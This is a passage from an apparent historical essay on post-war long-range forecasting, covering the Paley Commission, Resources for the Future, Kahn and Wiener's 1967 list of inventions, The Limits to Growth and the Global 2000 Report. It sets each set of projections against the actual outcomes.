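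George Terborgh made a different objection in *The Bogey of Economic Maturity* (1945), published by a federation of equipment makers. He argued that population growth had slowed and the frontier had closed by the end of the nineteenth century without causing a depression. A slower-growing population also has a different mix of ages and saves less, which offsets some of the fall in investment. Hansen disputed the evidence and replied that the right policies could prevent stagnation. But Terborgh's historical argument concerned decades when the federal government was small, so the size of the post-war budget does not answer it.

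## American resource projections of 1952 and 1963

By 1951 American planners worried more about shortages of copper and oil than about unemployment. The Korean War had sharply raised the prices of raw materials, and in January of that year President Truman appointed a commission under William S. Paley to study the country's long-range needs. Its report, *Resources for Freedom* (1952), looked ahead to 1975. Paley then founded a research institute, Resources for the Future, which extended the projections to 2000 in *Resources in America's Future* (1963). Both groups had to forecast output before they could forecast demand for materials, since a bigger economy generally uses more of them. They therefore had to decide how to allow for inventions in both forecasts.

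### Workers, hours and output per hour

The Paley Commission forecast output by multiplying three numbers. It expected the labour force to grow from 63 million in 1950 to 82 million in 1975 (a factor of 1.30), the working week to shrink by 15 per cent (0.85) and output per hour to rise by 2.5 per cent a year (1.85 over 25 years). The 2.5 per cent included the effect of anything invented by 1975. The product of the three factors is 2.04, so output would double, growing by 2.8 per cent a year. The commission rounded this to 3 per cent and noted that the economy had averaged about the same rate over the previous century.

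The economist Richard Cooper compared the commission's projections with the actual figures for 1972 in *Resource Needs Revisited* (1975). He thought this fair because the commission had told readers to take "1975" as some time in the 1970s, and because 1972, like 1950, was a year of economic recovery.

| | Projected rise, 1950–75 | Actual rise, 1950–72 |
|---|---|---|
| Gross national product | 100% | 123% |
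| Population | 27% | 37% |
| Private investment | 40% | 80% |
| Construction | 30% | 60% |
| Producers' durable equipment | 50% | 141% |
| Consumer durables | 40% | 202% |

Gross national product (GNP), a measure similar to GDP, grew 3.6 per cent a year on Cooper's figures, 0.8 percentage points faster than projected. The resource economist Hans Landsberg, looking back in 1987, measured growth as far as 1975 and got 3.3 per cent, which reduces the gap to 0.5 points. But 1975 was a year of deep recession, so Cooper's figure is the better guide to the trend.

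About half of the 0.8-point error came from population. The commission, advised by the Census Bureau, expected 193 million Americans in 1975, but there were 216 million. Like Hansen, it had not foreseen how long the baby boom would last. It also did not foresee how many women would take jobs, and their entry helped raise the labour force to 95 million. Output per person grew about 2.2 per cent a year to 1972, 0.4 of a point faster than the 1.8 per cent that the projections imply.

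The commission's forecast of the composition of output was much less accurate. It expected spending on consumer durables such as cars and refrigerators to rise by 40 per cent, but spending tripled. Cooper blames the idea, still common in 1950, that households would soon have all the goods they wanted. Americans had about 40 million telephones in 1950, and the commission could not see how they would pay for more than 60 to 75 million in 1975. By 1972 they had 116 million, and the number was growing by about 5 million a year. Keynes had made the same mistake about wants, but it affected his growth forecast less because he did not calculate total output from what people would buy.

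### Too little output and too many minerals

The commission overestimated American consumption of 17 of the 24 minerals that Cooper checked, even though the economy grew more than projected. The commission's average error was 46 per cent.

Cooper considered several explanations. Higher prices might have discouraged use, but prices moved in the direction that would support this for only 13 of the 24, and the relationship was weak. Recycling might have replaced newly mined metal, but scrap recovery fell short of the commission's projections for all six metals it had considered. Americans might have been importing minerals inside finished goods. A rough calculation suggested that exports contained about as much, but Cooper wanted a closer study before ruling this out. He concluded that the commission had ignored technical change beyond what was known in 1950. Firms had found substitutes and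 learned to get more output from each ton of material faster than the commission had allowed for.

The commission handled inventions inconsistently. It extrapolated a trend for output but based its materials forecast on known technologies, in effect assuming that future inventions would save a great deal of labour but hardly any copper.

The two errors could offset each other. The commission assumed that energy use would rise in step with GNP, and so projected a 97 per cent increase by 1975. Energy use had risen 112 per cent by 1972, about what the same rule would have given with the right GNP. Landsberg remarks that the commission's energy projection was better than its reasoning, since it had stressed how much more efficiently people could use energy and then assumed no improvement.

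The commission did make a few bold guesses about technology, with mixed results. It projected that magnesium use would rise nearly twentyfold. Engineers at the time had high hopes for titanium, which takes magnesium to produce, and were beginning to talk of magnesium engine blocks, but magnesium consumption rose less than sixfold. Coal use rose only 6 per cent by 1972, not the projected 54 per cent, partly because railways replaced steam locomotives with diesels faster than the commission expected. Its report contains no hint of the later revolutions in electronics and biotechnology.

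### Congress takes the Depression out of the trend

The staff of Congress's Joint Economic Committee had been estimating the economy's potential output since 1950, and in 1954 they published a study of its growth over the next decade. *The Potential Economic Growth in the United States* (Knowles, 1960) succeeded that study and extended to 1975, the same end year the Paley Commission had chosen.

James Knowles fitted an equation to American output from 1909 to 1958. It related output to the hours people could work, the capital available per hour, the average age of that capital, a few smaller influences, and a steady time trend that represented everything else, including research and education. The trend was 2.07 per cent a year and accounted for between half and two-thirds of the growth in output. This trend is closely related to total factor productivity (TFP).

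The data alone did not determine that number, because capital per hour had risen so steadily that the equation could hardly separate its effect from the effect of time. Knowles therefore fixed the weight on capital at 0.35 and kept the trend close to what Solow and another economist, John Kendrick, had found. He rejected two versions of the equation, with trends of zero and 2.9 per cent, partly because they disagreed with earlier work. Only those two versions gave a noticeably different output for 1975, so most of the uncertainty about the future was uncertainty about technology, which he settled by judgement.

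Knowles published a low, a middle and a high path, in which potential output grew 3.5, 4.0 and 4.6 per cent a year. Actual output had grown only 2.9 per cent a year since 1909. He did not get the higher rates by assuming faster technical progress, since all three paths use the same time trend. He projected faster growth mainly because he did not expect another depression. Without one, firms would keep investing, their equipment would stay newer and more people would look for work. He called his assumptions conservative, and would not be surprised if the growth of research made technology improve faster.

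He was right that no depression would come before 1975, but growth still fell short. Because the economy was running about 7 per cent below potential in 1959, the three paths meant growth of 4.2, 4.7 and 5.2 per cent a year from its actual level. Knowles's figures for the 1950s and Landsberg's for 1950 to 1975 together imply that output grew about 3.3 per cent a year from 1959 to 1975, 1.4 points less than the middle path. Growth from 1959 to 1972, before the recession, was about 4 per cent a year, still below the lowest path.

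In eight years the official projection of annual growth to 1975 rose from 2.8 per cent, which was too low, to a middle figure of 4.0 per cent for potential output, which was too high. Optimism about inventions explains little of the change. The Paley Commission expected total hours of work to grow by about 0.4 per cent a year, while Knowles's middle path assumed 1.2 per cent, and this difference accounts for 0.8 of the 1.2 points between the two projections. Projected growth in output per hour rose only from 2.5 to about 2.8 per cent a year. The baby boom and fifteen years without a slump had changed what planners considered normal.

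### Resources in America's Future

In their 1963 study, Landsberg, Leonard Fischman and Joseph Fisher began with population, the labour force and GNP, and worked out how much Americans would want of things such as food, housing, heat and transport. They translated those wants into materials such as steel, timber and textile fibre, allowing for one material to replace another, and then into demands on land, water, fuels and ores, which they compared with likely supplies. They assumed that prices would roughly follow past trends. They admitted this was unrealistic, but letting prices adjust would have hidden the possible shortages they wanted to find.

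Resources for the Future did almost every step of its 1963 projections at a low, a medium and a high level. A problem was nearly certain if even the low path strained the supply of something, and there was probably none if the high path didn't. The three projections of GNP for 1980 were $960 billion, $1,060 billion and $1,250 billion in constant dollars, or growth of 3.3, 3.8 and 4.6 per cent a year from $504 billion in 1960. The medium path continued at nearly the same pace to $2,200 billion in 2000. Fischman, Landsberg and Fisher (1963) were optimistic about supplies on the condition that there would be continuing gains in technology, better political and social arrangements and fairly free trade, and they assumed no big war or depression.

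In its 1963 study, Resources for the Future deliberately broke with normal practice on technology. It noted that many projection-makers assumed no technical change at all because the uncertainties were so numerous, but it thought it "better to guess, even on slender evidence, than to ignore". It gave the example of the railways, where someone in the early 1920s who had idly speculated about diesel locomotives would have projected coal and oil demand better than someone who assumed that locomotives would always have boilers.

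The example is good, and the Paley Commission's trouble with coal supports it. But diesel engines already existed in the 1920s, so the rule helps with inventions whose spread is uncertain and not with those nobody has thought of. The example also uses a guess that would have proved right, whereas a planner following the same rule in 1950 might well have chosen magnesium.

The rule also had little effect on the projected growth rate. Rex Daly, a government agricultural economist, wrote in the 1963 review *Long-Run Economic Projections* that the study apparently computed GNP from projected employment and an assumed trend in output per worker. The guesses about technology mainly affected the projected mix of materials.

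Daly doubted that anyone could do much better. He pointed out that about a quarter of large manufacturers' sales in 1962 came from products they had not been making ten years earlier, and that no board of directors in the 1920s or 1930s would have taken seriously a projection built on atomic energy, space flight and television. He wrote that acceptable projections stay close to long-run trends and seldom reveal great technological developments. But he criticized the amount of detail, which included 22 pages of projected industrial output and the size of the armed forces in 2000, and thought far less would have been enough to reach the main conclusions.

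### The score in 2000

The medium path projected that GNP would grow 3.8 per cent a year from 1960 to 2000. Fogel's figures for 1950 to 1999, after removing the roughly 40 per cent rise in output during the 1950s, imply that actual growth was about 3.4 per cent a year. The projection was therefore about 0.4 of a percentage point a year too high, and output in 2000 was about 14 per cent below the projected level.

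The 1963 study overestimated total output in 2000 entirely because it overestimated population. It expected 331 million Americans that year, but the census counted 281 million, and the country did not reach 330 million until 2020. Output per person grew by about 2.2 per cent a year, almost exactly as the medium projection implied. That is very accurate for a forty-year forecast written before the microprocessor, though extending the 2 per cent trend would have done nearly as well.

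The Paley Commission underestimated future births because it did not foresee how long the baby boom would last. Its successors had just lived through the boom, which led them to expect too many births. Daly suspected at the time that the date when forecasters chose their population assumption mattered as much as their reasons for choosing it. Official and private studies from the early 1960s put the population in 2000 at 331 to 380 million, and their GNP projections for that year were within 8 per cent of one another. Almost all the studies started from the same Census Bureau projections, so their agreement was weak evidence that any of them was right.

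Energy demand was a harder test for Resources for the Future's *Resources in the Next 40 Years*, which projected that it would triple by 2000. The study improved on the 1952 projection by expecting energy use to grow about one percentage point a year more slowly than GNP, instead of at the same rate. Energy use grew by a factor of about 2.2. The projection was too low in the 1960s, even though the study had output about right, but too high by 2000 because Americans learned to use energy much more efficiently after the 1973 oil embargo.

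The study also guessed that nuclear reactors would supply nearly half of the country's electricity by 2000, but they supplied about a fifth. It correctly identified a new technology that would matter but overestimated how far it would spread. It made a similar mistake with an old technology, estimating that private vehicles would outnumber people aged 20 or over by 2000 if the trends of 1930 to 1960 continued.

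### Landsberg's obstacles

Landsberg reviewed his own projections more than once. Koomey, Craig and colleagues (2003) complain in *Improving Long-Range Energy Modeling* that forecasters rarely look back, and they rank one of his retrospectives among the best. Resources for the Future (1975) published his list of six obstacles to useful projections in June 1975, the year many post-war forecasts came due.

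Technology heads Landsberg's list of obstacles to forecasting. He thought both the direction and the speed of technical change were hard to foresee, and the forecasts for diesels and nuclear power were wrong mainly about speed. He also named changes in public policy, at home and abroad, and shifts in basic quantities such as population growth. Another obstacle was new public concerns, above all about the environment. Words such as "environment" and "ecology" do not appear in the index of the 1952 report, and hostility to nuclear power later helped to defeat the breeder reactor, one of the report's hoped-for technologies. The world resource models of the 1970s, *The Limits to Growth* (1972) and the *Global 2000 Report* (1980), made such concerns central.

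His most useful warning is about relationships that have held steady for decades for reasons nobody understands. They are convenient for calculation, but they may conceal opposing trends that later stop offsetting each other. Two examples are the link between energy and GNP and the steady growth of output per hour, which slowed sharply around 1973. A forecaster in 1963 had no obvious way to tell that output per person would stay close to its trend while energy use would not.

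The last obstacle is that readers misuse projections. Landsberg expected this to happen even if projectors made a projection's purpose unmistakably clear, as he wanted them to. Knowles carefully described his growth rates as potentials that depended on policy, and put the economy's maximum at 4.6 per cent a year. Time magazine reported the figure as 5.2 per cent, which included the one-off gain from recovering to full employment.

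## Kahn and Wiener in 1967: a growth trend and a list of inventions

In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 inventions they expected by 2000 alongside projections of national output. The resource planners, by contrast, had left their guesses about technology implicit in projections of steel and coal. Kahn was a physicist and nuclear strategist who had co-founded the Hudson Institute, a research centre whose clients included the US Air Force, and Wiener was a sociologist on its staff. The book established Kahn as the leading figure in the new field of futurology. Because the same people made both kinds of forecast for the same years, the two can be compared directly.

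### The surprise-free projection

Kahn and Wiener summarised their method in an article in *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), an issue of *Daedalus* devoted to the work of a commission on the future. They began with long-running trends, some of them centuries old, such as rising wealth, the growth of cities and the organised pursuit of science. They added baselines for measurable quantities such as population and output, and carried both forward in line with the expectations of the time. They called the result a surprise-free projection, and defined it as the one that "seems less surprising than any other specific possibility".

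Kahn and Wiener's method differs a little from extending every trend unchanged. Extending the trend in world population gave 7.2 billion people in 2000, but they expected growth to slow in most countries and projected 6.4 billion. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that it would be "very surprising" if the next 33 years produced no surprises. They had listed the main events of 1900–33 and 1933–66, including two world wars, the Depression and the end of the European empires, and judged that nobody speculating in 1900 or 1933 would have predicted most of them. They meant their surprise-free projection as a standard for comparison and sketched eight variations on it. They also conceded that many futures look about equally likely, so anyone who wants to explore particular ones must to some extent "make them up".

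Unusually, Kahn and Wiener listed what they had left out. Their exclusions included war, revolution, famine, depression, economic stagnation, a revival of fascism, cheap doomsday weapons, and Chinese growth of 10 per cent a year. By official figures, China grew at close to that rate from 1978 to 2000, a possibility they had considered and set aside. They did not list the break-up of the Soviet Union, although some of their variations involved a weaker Communist movement. They assumed that the borders of established states would hardly change.

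### What they projected for 2000

Kahn and Wiener gave a range for the United States in 1965 dollars. The table compares it with the actual outcome, converted to the same prices.

| United States | 1965 | Low estimate, 2000 | High estimate, 2000 | Actual, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total output (GNP) | $692 billion | under $1,500 billion | nearly $4,000 billion | about $2,150 billion |
| Output per person | $3,560 | under $5,000 | over $15,000 | about $7,650 |
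| Annual growth, total | | 2.2% | 5.1% | 3.3% |
| Annual growth, per person | | 1.0% | 4.2% | 2.2% |

The outcome fell inside the range, but this is weak evidence of skill because the range was so wide. It spanned more than 3 percentage points of annual growth per person, compared with 0.7 of a point for Keynes's forecast. The long-run American trend of about 2 per cent is well inside Kahn and Wiener's range.

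The best estimate is a better test. The article gives no figure for it, but places it close to the top of the range for total output and elsewhere forecasts a population of 320 million Americans. If "close to the top" means $3,200 billion to $4,000 billion, output per person would have been $10,000 to $12,500. That implies growth of 3.0 to 3.7 per cent a year, which is 0.8 to 1.5 points too high. Growth in total output was overestimated by 1.2 to 1.8 points. The population forecast was also too high, by 39 million, as were most forecasts made during or just after the baby boom.

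The best estimate was too high mainly because Kahn and Wiener extended the post-war boom rather than the longer record. They thought the boom would last because governments had learned to keep their economies stable and growing, and said they would have been less optimistic if the post-war world had swung between boom and slump as the inter-war world had. Knowles had given much the same reason for his optimism in 1960. If they had applied the 2 per cent trend to the 1965 figure, Kahn and Wiener would have projected about $7,100 per person, within 7 per cent of the actual figure.

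Japan was the country Kahn and Wiener most expected to rise. Its output per person was less than $1,000 in 1965, and they forecast that by 2000 it would be in their richest group, the "visibly postindustrial" countries, with at least $4,000. This required growth of at least 4.0 per cent a year. In comparable prices, Japanese output per person actually grew 3.7 per cent a year, to about 3.6 times its 1965 level, so the forecast was too high by at least 0.3 percentage points. They may well have had a much higher figure in mind, since they listed Japan directly after the United States, although they said they would not defend the exact order.

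The comparison depends heavily on the choice of prices. A dollar bought 360 yen in 1965 and about 108 in 2000, so at market exchange rates Japan's output per person in 2000 looked higher than America's. Adjusted for what money buys in each country, it was 28 per cent lower than America's, and also lower than Canada's.

According to *The Shape of Tomorrow*, Time's review of the book, Kahn and Wiener expected Japan to rise from fifth to third among industrial powers by 2000. It got there far sooner. Science and Engineering Indicators' *Real GDP and real GDP per capita for selected regions/countries* (2008) shows that Japan's economy grew 11.6 per cent a year between 1965 and 1970, going from slightly smaller than West Germany's to a third larger. Forecasters then extrapolated this growth too. In 1970 Kahn thought there was at least an even chance that by 1975 most people would expect similar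 growth to continue for another 25 years. The OECD projected that Japan would grow 10.2 per cent a year in the 1970s, but output rose over the decade by only about a third as much as that rate implied. In the 1990s Japanese output per person grew by 0.9 per cent a year.

The Soviet forecast failed. Kahn and Wiener put Soviet income at about $1,500 a head and expected the country to be "early postindustrial" by 2000, with income above roughly $4,000 a head. This implied growth of at least 2.8 per cent a year. By 2000 the Soviet Union no longer existed, and its former territory had produced a quarter less in 1998 than in 1973, despite having more people. Their range for West Germany, $316 billion to $732 billion, is hard to score because the country absorbed East Germany in 1990.

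### A hundred inventions

The list of inventions appears in both the book and the article, and readers paid much more attention to it than to the growth figures. Kahn and Wiener described it as 100 areas in which innovation would "almost certainly" occur, and thought each was important enough to make a significant difference by itself. The items range from lasers and pocket phones to programmed dreams. They expected most readers to welcome the first 25, while the next 25, which include weather control and new ways of monitoring people, were controversial. They added the other 50 partly to show how easily anyone could compile such a list.

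Daniel Bell, the sociologist who chaired the commission, wrote in the same issue that no reliable method of forecasting existed, even for technology, and complained that public interest in the future had become an interest in gadgets. He expected the America of 2000 to be more like the America of 1967 than different from it. But he expected the computer to have a vast effect, through a national system of giant central machines with terminals in homes and offices.

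Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, tested the list after the deadline had passed. Eight judges with backgrounds in science and industry independently rated each item on a five-point scale: 1 for a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 for a good one that had come true, 3 for something that might still happen, 4 for a plain mistake, and 5 for a prediction that made the judge wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. Albright averaged the ratings and counted an item as accurate if the average was 2 or lower. This test is fairly strict, because if seven judges gave an item a 2 and the eighth gave it a 4, the average was 2.25 and the item failed.

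About 45 per cent of the items passed. The four that scored best were cheap high-capacity communications, widespread use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and many uses of lasers. The four that scored worst were human hibernation for months or years, human hibernation for hours or days, nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, and cheap, effective ground-based defence against ballistic missiles.

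Albright also sorted the items into nine fields. About 80 per cent were correct in computers and communications, compared with half or less in each of the others, which included health, transport, materials, aerospace and defence. He attributes the difference to trends already visible in 1967. Computing and communications equipment was steadily becoming more capable and cheaper, so a forecaster could work out roughly what people would be able to afford to do with it. Hibernation had no comparable cost trend. On this account, Kahn and Wiener forecast computing well because they could extrapolate a trend, as they did for output.

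The British economist John Kay reviewed the article at the end of the century and reached a similar view. He credits Kahn and Wiener with predicting automated banking, fax machines and colour copying, as well as mobile phones, which they mentioned only as a possibility. He finds very few successes outside electronics. No one commutes by personal flying platform, artificial moons do not light cities, and power stations still mostly burn fossil fuels. He also says that they missed the personal computer and expected everyone to use a terminal. This is a little harsh, since item 84 is a home computer that would run the household and communicate with the outside world.

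Some of the inventions counted as misses arrived after 2000. Reusing rocket boosters to make launches cheaper (item 68) became routine in the late 2010s, and effective drugs for appetite and weight control (item 16) spread in the 2020s. Scoring the list again today would yield more hits, but these inventions came too late to contribute to the growth forecast for the years up to 2000.

### How sure were they?

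Whether 45 correct predictions out of 100 is a good result depends on how hard the predictions were and how confident the forecasters claimed to be. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, written for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, argues that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident. They wrote that for each item one could find a responsible opinion that it was very likely to arrive before 2000, and added, "We would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates." If they meant that 90 to 95 of the 100 would happen, they were right about half as often as they expected. Muehlhauser compares this with experiments in which untrained people who said they were 90 per cent sure of their answers to general-knowledge questions were right 70 to 80 per cent of the time.

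The sentence might mean they agreed only that 90 to 95 of the items had a "great likelihood" of arriving, perhaps a probability anywhere from 65 to 90 per cent. Muehlhauser rejects this milder reading because the book goes on to list 25 "less likely" possibilities, which Kahn and Wiener called even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 correspond to probabilities between 17 and 83 per cent. If the 25 were less likely than the 100, then each of the 100 must have had a probability above 83 per cent.

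That inference is suggestive but not conclusive, because it holds only if every item on the long list was likelier than every item on the short one, and Kahn and Wiener may have meant only that this was generally so. Even on that milder reading, if 90 to 95 items each had a probability of 65 to 90 per cent, they should have expected roughly 60 to 85 hits, well above 45.

The vague wording of many items is a more serious problem. "New techniques for keeping physically fit" was among the items the judges disagreed about most, since almost any outcome could be judged to satisfy it or not. Kahn and Wiener also promise innovation in 100 *areas*, which is a weaker claim than that each item will become common, so a generous reader could count many items as correct. Muehlhauser acknowledges the problem and notes that Kahn and Wiener denied trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, though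 he thinks readers would naturally take hundreds of their statements as predictions.

He also notes that nobody polled experts in 1967 on the same 100 items, so there is no baseline for judging whether Kahn and Wiener knew more than their contemporaries. Widespread business use of computers may have been easy to predict at the time, and satellite television harder. The claim of overconfidence does not depend on a baseline, since it compares their confidence with their own results. But the items were not independent, because several rested on the same beliefs, for example that nuclear technology would become cheap and acceptable, so one wrong belief could produce several misses.

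### The list against the growth path

More than half of the inventions on the list failed to arrive, yet American output per person grew slightly faster than its long-run average during the period. Growth evidently did not depend on those inventions. Kahn and Wiener had not calculated output from the list, so the missing items did not change their growth figures.

Kahn and Wiener also could not have calculated their growth trend from the list, because the list, like the federal survey of 1937, has no estimate of what each invention would add to output. Many of the items would have added little, since weapons, programmed dreams and easier cosmetic changes do not do much for productivity, and GDP measures some new goods badly. Even knowing in 1967 exactly which 45 items would pass Albright's test would not have given them a growth rate. Their foresight about computing, the field they predicted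 best, would not have helped either, since productivity growth slowed after 1973 while computers spread.

Even so, the growth estimate was too high, and Kay's essay suggests that this error and the errors in the list may have a common source. He observes that productivity in most rich countries grew more slowly in the 25 years after 1970 than in the 25 years before. In his view, a forecaster in 1966 who extended the recent pace of change would have expected far more than arrived in transport, materials, medicines and daily life, and too little only in electronics. Kay took this as evidence that the official statistics were right and that technology as a whole had not sped up.

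If he is right, mistakes about particular inventions are harmless to a forecast of total output only when unexpected inventions roughly make up for the expected ones that never come. A mistake about the general pace of invention is not offset in this way, because it pushes the whole list and the growth rate in the same direction. Kahn and Wiener's low estimate allowed for a slower pace, but their best estimate did not.

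## The Limits to Growth (1972) and the Global 2000 Report (1980)

Kahn and Wiener left famine, depression and economic stagnation out of their surprise-free projection. Five years later a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published a computer model of the world economy in which growth usually ended in something like all three. The Club of Rome, a private group of businessmen, scientists and officials, had commissioned the work. Meadows, Meadows and colleagues (1972) concluded in *The Limits to Growth* that if existing trends continued, growth would reach its limits within a hundred years, and that a sudden decline in population and industry would probably follow. The book sold millions of copies. In 1980 the US government published the Global 2000 Report, its own gloomy study of the period to 2000.

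### How World3 works

The MIT team's model, World3, follows five quantities, or stocks, from 1900 to 2100: population, capital, food, non-renewable resources and pollution. It treats the world as a single place and all minerals and fuels as one resource. It represents pollution as one class of long-lived pollutants, such as lead and mercury. About a hundred cause-and-effect links connect the stocks.

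Two of the links form loops that drive growth. More people have more babies, and more factories produce more output, some of which is used to build more factories. Other loops hold growth back. If food per person falls, more people die. Pollution shortens lives and reduces harvests. As the resource runs down, extracting what is left takes more capital, which leaves less for everything else. In the model, extraction takes 5 per cent of industrial capital until nearly half the resource has gone, but 60 per cent once only a quarter remains.

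These restraints work slowly. A pollutant may take decades to harm anyone, and a population keeps growing long after families become smaller because many of its members are still young. Population and industry therefore grow past the level the planet can support before anything stops them, and then fall.

World3 has no prices. In a market, a scarce metal becomes expensive, so users economise and look for substitutes. The team built a separate model of a single resource that did include prices, and tried it on chromium. Known reserves would last about 420 years at the 1970 rate of use, but only 95 if use kept growing at 2.6 per cent a year. With prices and substitution included, they would last 125 years.

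The "standard run" assumes no great change in human values or in how the world economy works. It starts from a resource supply that would last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. Industry grows until extraction takes so much capital that investment can't replace worn-out machines. The industrial base then collapses, along with farming and health services, which depend on it for fertiliser, fuel and equipment. Population keeps rising for a while, then falls.

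### Where technology enters

Meadows and colleagues found no way to represent technology as a single variable, since a contraceptive pill and an oil rig affect different parts of the system. Instead they changed the model's assumptions one technology at a time, with most changes taking effect in the simulated year 1975, and then reran the model.

| Assumptions added to the standard run | What then ends growth |
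|---|---|
| None | Resource depletion |
| Twice the resources | Pollution |
| Twice the resources, and recycling that cuts new resource use per unit of output to a quarter | Pollution |
| The same, and pollution per unit of output cut to a quarter | Food shortage, once arable land runs out |
| The same, and crop yields doubled | Pollution |
| The same pollution control and recycling, with perfect birth control in place of higher yields | Food shortage, about 20 years later |
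| All of these together | Soil erosion, resource depletion and pollution at once |

The technologies fail because each brings only one improvement, as in a forecast from known technologies, while growth continues. In the run with doubled yields, pollution per unit of output falls to a quarter, but industrial output soon quadruples, so total pollution returns to its earlier level.

World3 implicitly includes continuing technical progress in one place, its assumption that industrial output is proportional to industrial capital. Doubling the number of factories therefore doubles output, whereas in Solow's growth accounting it would do so only if the workforce also doubled or TFP rose. In the 1960s, world industrial output was growing by 7 per cent a year and population by 2 per cent. If capital also grew by 7 per cent and its share was 0.35, capital and labour would account for about 3.75 points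 of the growth, and TFP for the other 3.25.

The growth part of the model extrapolates a trend that already reflects a great deal of invention, while the limits part includes inventions one by one. The Paley Commission had treated invention in the same two ways in 1952.

Meadows and colleagues had very little evidence on how pollution affects life expectancy, but they put a best guess in the model because leaving the effect out would have been a bigger error. Resources for the Future had applied the same rule to technology in 1963. Yet Meadows and colleagues left "steady technological progress" out of the model, listing it with peace and education as too hard to predict.

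*The Limits to Growth* accepts a role for technology. In the model runs that avoid collapse, society adopts recycling and pollution control but also stops population and industrial capital from growing. One such run reaches an average income of $1,800 per person, three times the world average at the time.

### What the book said about 2000

Turner (2008), in *A comparison of The Limits to Growth with 30 years of reality*, points out that the world economy is still growing in 2000 in every run of *The Limits to Growth*, and that the standard run collapses around the middle of the twenty-first century. Many people wrongly believe that the book predicted collapse by 2000, and Turner found this error in journals, schoolbooks and a United Nations report.

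Some of the confusion comes from a table of mineral reserves, which is separate from the model. If known reserves would last *s* years at today's rate of use, and use grows at rate *r*, they will last ln(*rs* + 1)/*r* years. In the table, known copper reserves would last 36 years at constant use and 21 years if use grew by 4.6 per cent a year. Critics often quote the 21-year figure and ignore the next column, which assumes five times the known reserves and gives 48 years.

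Even the column that allowed for five times the known reserves was too pessimistic about copper, mainly because it overestimated demand. Growth of 4.6 per cent a year would have used about 1,000 million tons between 1970 and 2011. *The Limits of The Limits to Growth*, a critical review in Reason by the science writer Ronald Bailey, cites US Geological Survey figures that put actual production over that period at about 400 million tons, with 690 million still in reserve. Together these are about three and a half times the reserves in the 1972 table, so the fivefold allowance for new discoveries was not too small.

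The cropland calculation is another hypothetical made outside the model. The world used about 0.4 hectares of cropland per person, and the team expected 7 billion people by 2000. If yields did not rise, those people would need 2.8 billion hectares, which Bailey rounds up to 3 billion. At most 3.2 billion hectares could be farmed. Cropland grew from about 1.4 billion hectares in 1960 to 1.5 billion in 2000, when the population was about 6.1 billion. That was a quarter of a hectare per person, so yields must have risen by at least 60 per cent.

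The Limits to Growth said that each doubling of yields would postpone the shortage by about thirty years, and its World3 model allowed yields to rise as farmers used more capital. The calculation therefore shows how much the shortage depended on yields, but it does not forecast that they would stay flat. It works less well as a warning, because the book described a "desperate land shortage" before 2000 if land use per person and population growth stayed as they were, and readers could easily have missed that condition.

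*The Limits to Growth* also projected income per person in 2000 for ten large countries by extending their growth rates from seven years of the 1960s, and said the results would almost certainly not come true. Seven years of growth is a poor basis for a thirty-year projection. By Bailey's comparison in 2010 dollars, American output per person reached $44,000 rather than the projected $56,000, so the assumed growth rate was about 0.8 percentage points a year too high. The rate was about 3 points too high for Japan and nearly 3 points too low for China.

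### "Barring revolutionary advances in technology"

President Carter ordered the Global 2000 study in 1977, and thirteen federal agencies contributed. *The Global 2000 Report to the President* (Barney, 1980) projected that the world in 2000 would be more crowded, more polluted and more vulnerable to disruption, and that life for most people would be more precarious, "barring revolutionary advances in technology" or decisive action by governments.

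The Global 2000 Report's second condition about technology was that its projections described what was likely if there were no changes in "public policies, institutions, or rates of technological advance". This assumed that technology would keep improving at its existing rate, and excluded only faster progress. The assumed improvement was substantial. Food production was to rise by 90 per cent between 1970 and 2000 on only 4 per cent more arable land, so output per hectare had to rise by more than 80 per cent.

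The Global 2000 Report did not define "revolutionary", so the condition could excuse almost any error. If life in 2000 turned out better than projected, a defender could call some invention of the period revolutionary. The projections are easier to test than this condition.

| Global 2000 | Projection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| World output, growth per year | 3.6% | about 2.8% |
| World output per person, growth per year | 1.8% | about 1.2% |
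| World population in 2000 | 6.35 billion | about 6.1 billion |
| Food production, growth per year | 2.2% | at least 2.2% |
| Arable land, rise over about 30 years | 4% | about 4% |
| Real food prices | double | fell |

The outcomes for output, food and land come from Bailey's figures, which cover forty or fifty years up to about 2012, so they are only a rough guide to the period the agencies forecast. The output figures include the 2008 financial crisis, which makes the gap look somewhat larger than it was in 2000.

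The famously pessimistic report was thus too optimistic about economic growth, by roughly 0.8 of a percentage point a year in total and 0.6 per person. It was about right on how much food the world would grow and how much land this would take. Its serious error was the price of food. The agencies thought that farmers could nearly double production only at much higher cost, partly because fertiliser and irrigation depend on oil and gas. But according to *Half-Truths and Consequences* (Moore 1985), a critique from the conservative Heritage Foundation, real food prices were already lower in 1985 than in 1970. Ordinary progress had made food cheaper to grow as well as more plentiful, without any revolution in technology, so the condition does not excuse the error.

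The study was wrong about American energy use in the same way. It projected 160 quadrillion British thermal units in 2000, twice the 1980 level. By 1982 two federal departments had cut their own estimates for 2000 to between 90 and 97, and the actual figure was about 99. Like the projections of 1952 and 1963, this one allowed too little for people learning to use less energy.

Moore compares the assumption of unchanged policy to predicting that a train will hit a man standing on the line, as if he would not step aside. The comparison is a little unfair, since Barney hoped the report would prompt governments to change their policies. But some readers treated the projection as a forecast, as Landsberg had warned they would. The agricultural economist Gale Johnson told Moore that the expectation of higher food prices had helped to pass the Farm Bill of 1981, which fixed price supports years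 ahead. Prices did not rise as expected, and the government ended up paying farmers to grow less.

### The economists' objection

The main criticism of *The Limits to Growth*, made within two years of its publication, was that it allowed for too little technical progress. Reviewing it in the *New York Times* in 1972, the economists Peter Passell, Marc Roberts and Leonard Ross objected that its model, World3, let demand grow exponentially but put arbitrary limits on the technical progress that might meet it. (Turner points out that they wrongly claimed every run ends in collapse.) William Nordhaus, whose own 1973 energy model had a placeholder for a future energy source, the "backstop technology", criticised the prototype of World3 for leaving out technical progress. Also in 1973, a group at the University of Sussex added continuing progress to the parts of World3 that lacked it, and reported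 in *Models of Doom* that this postponed the collapse indefinitely.

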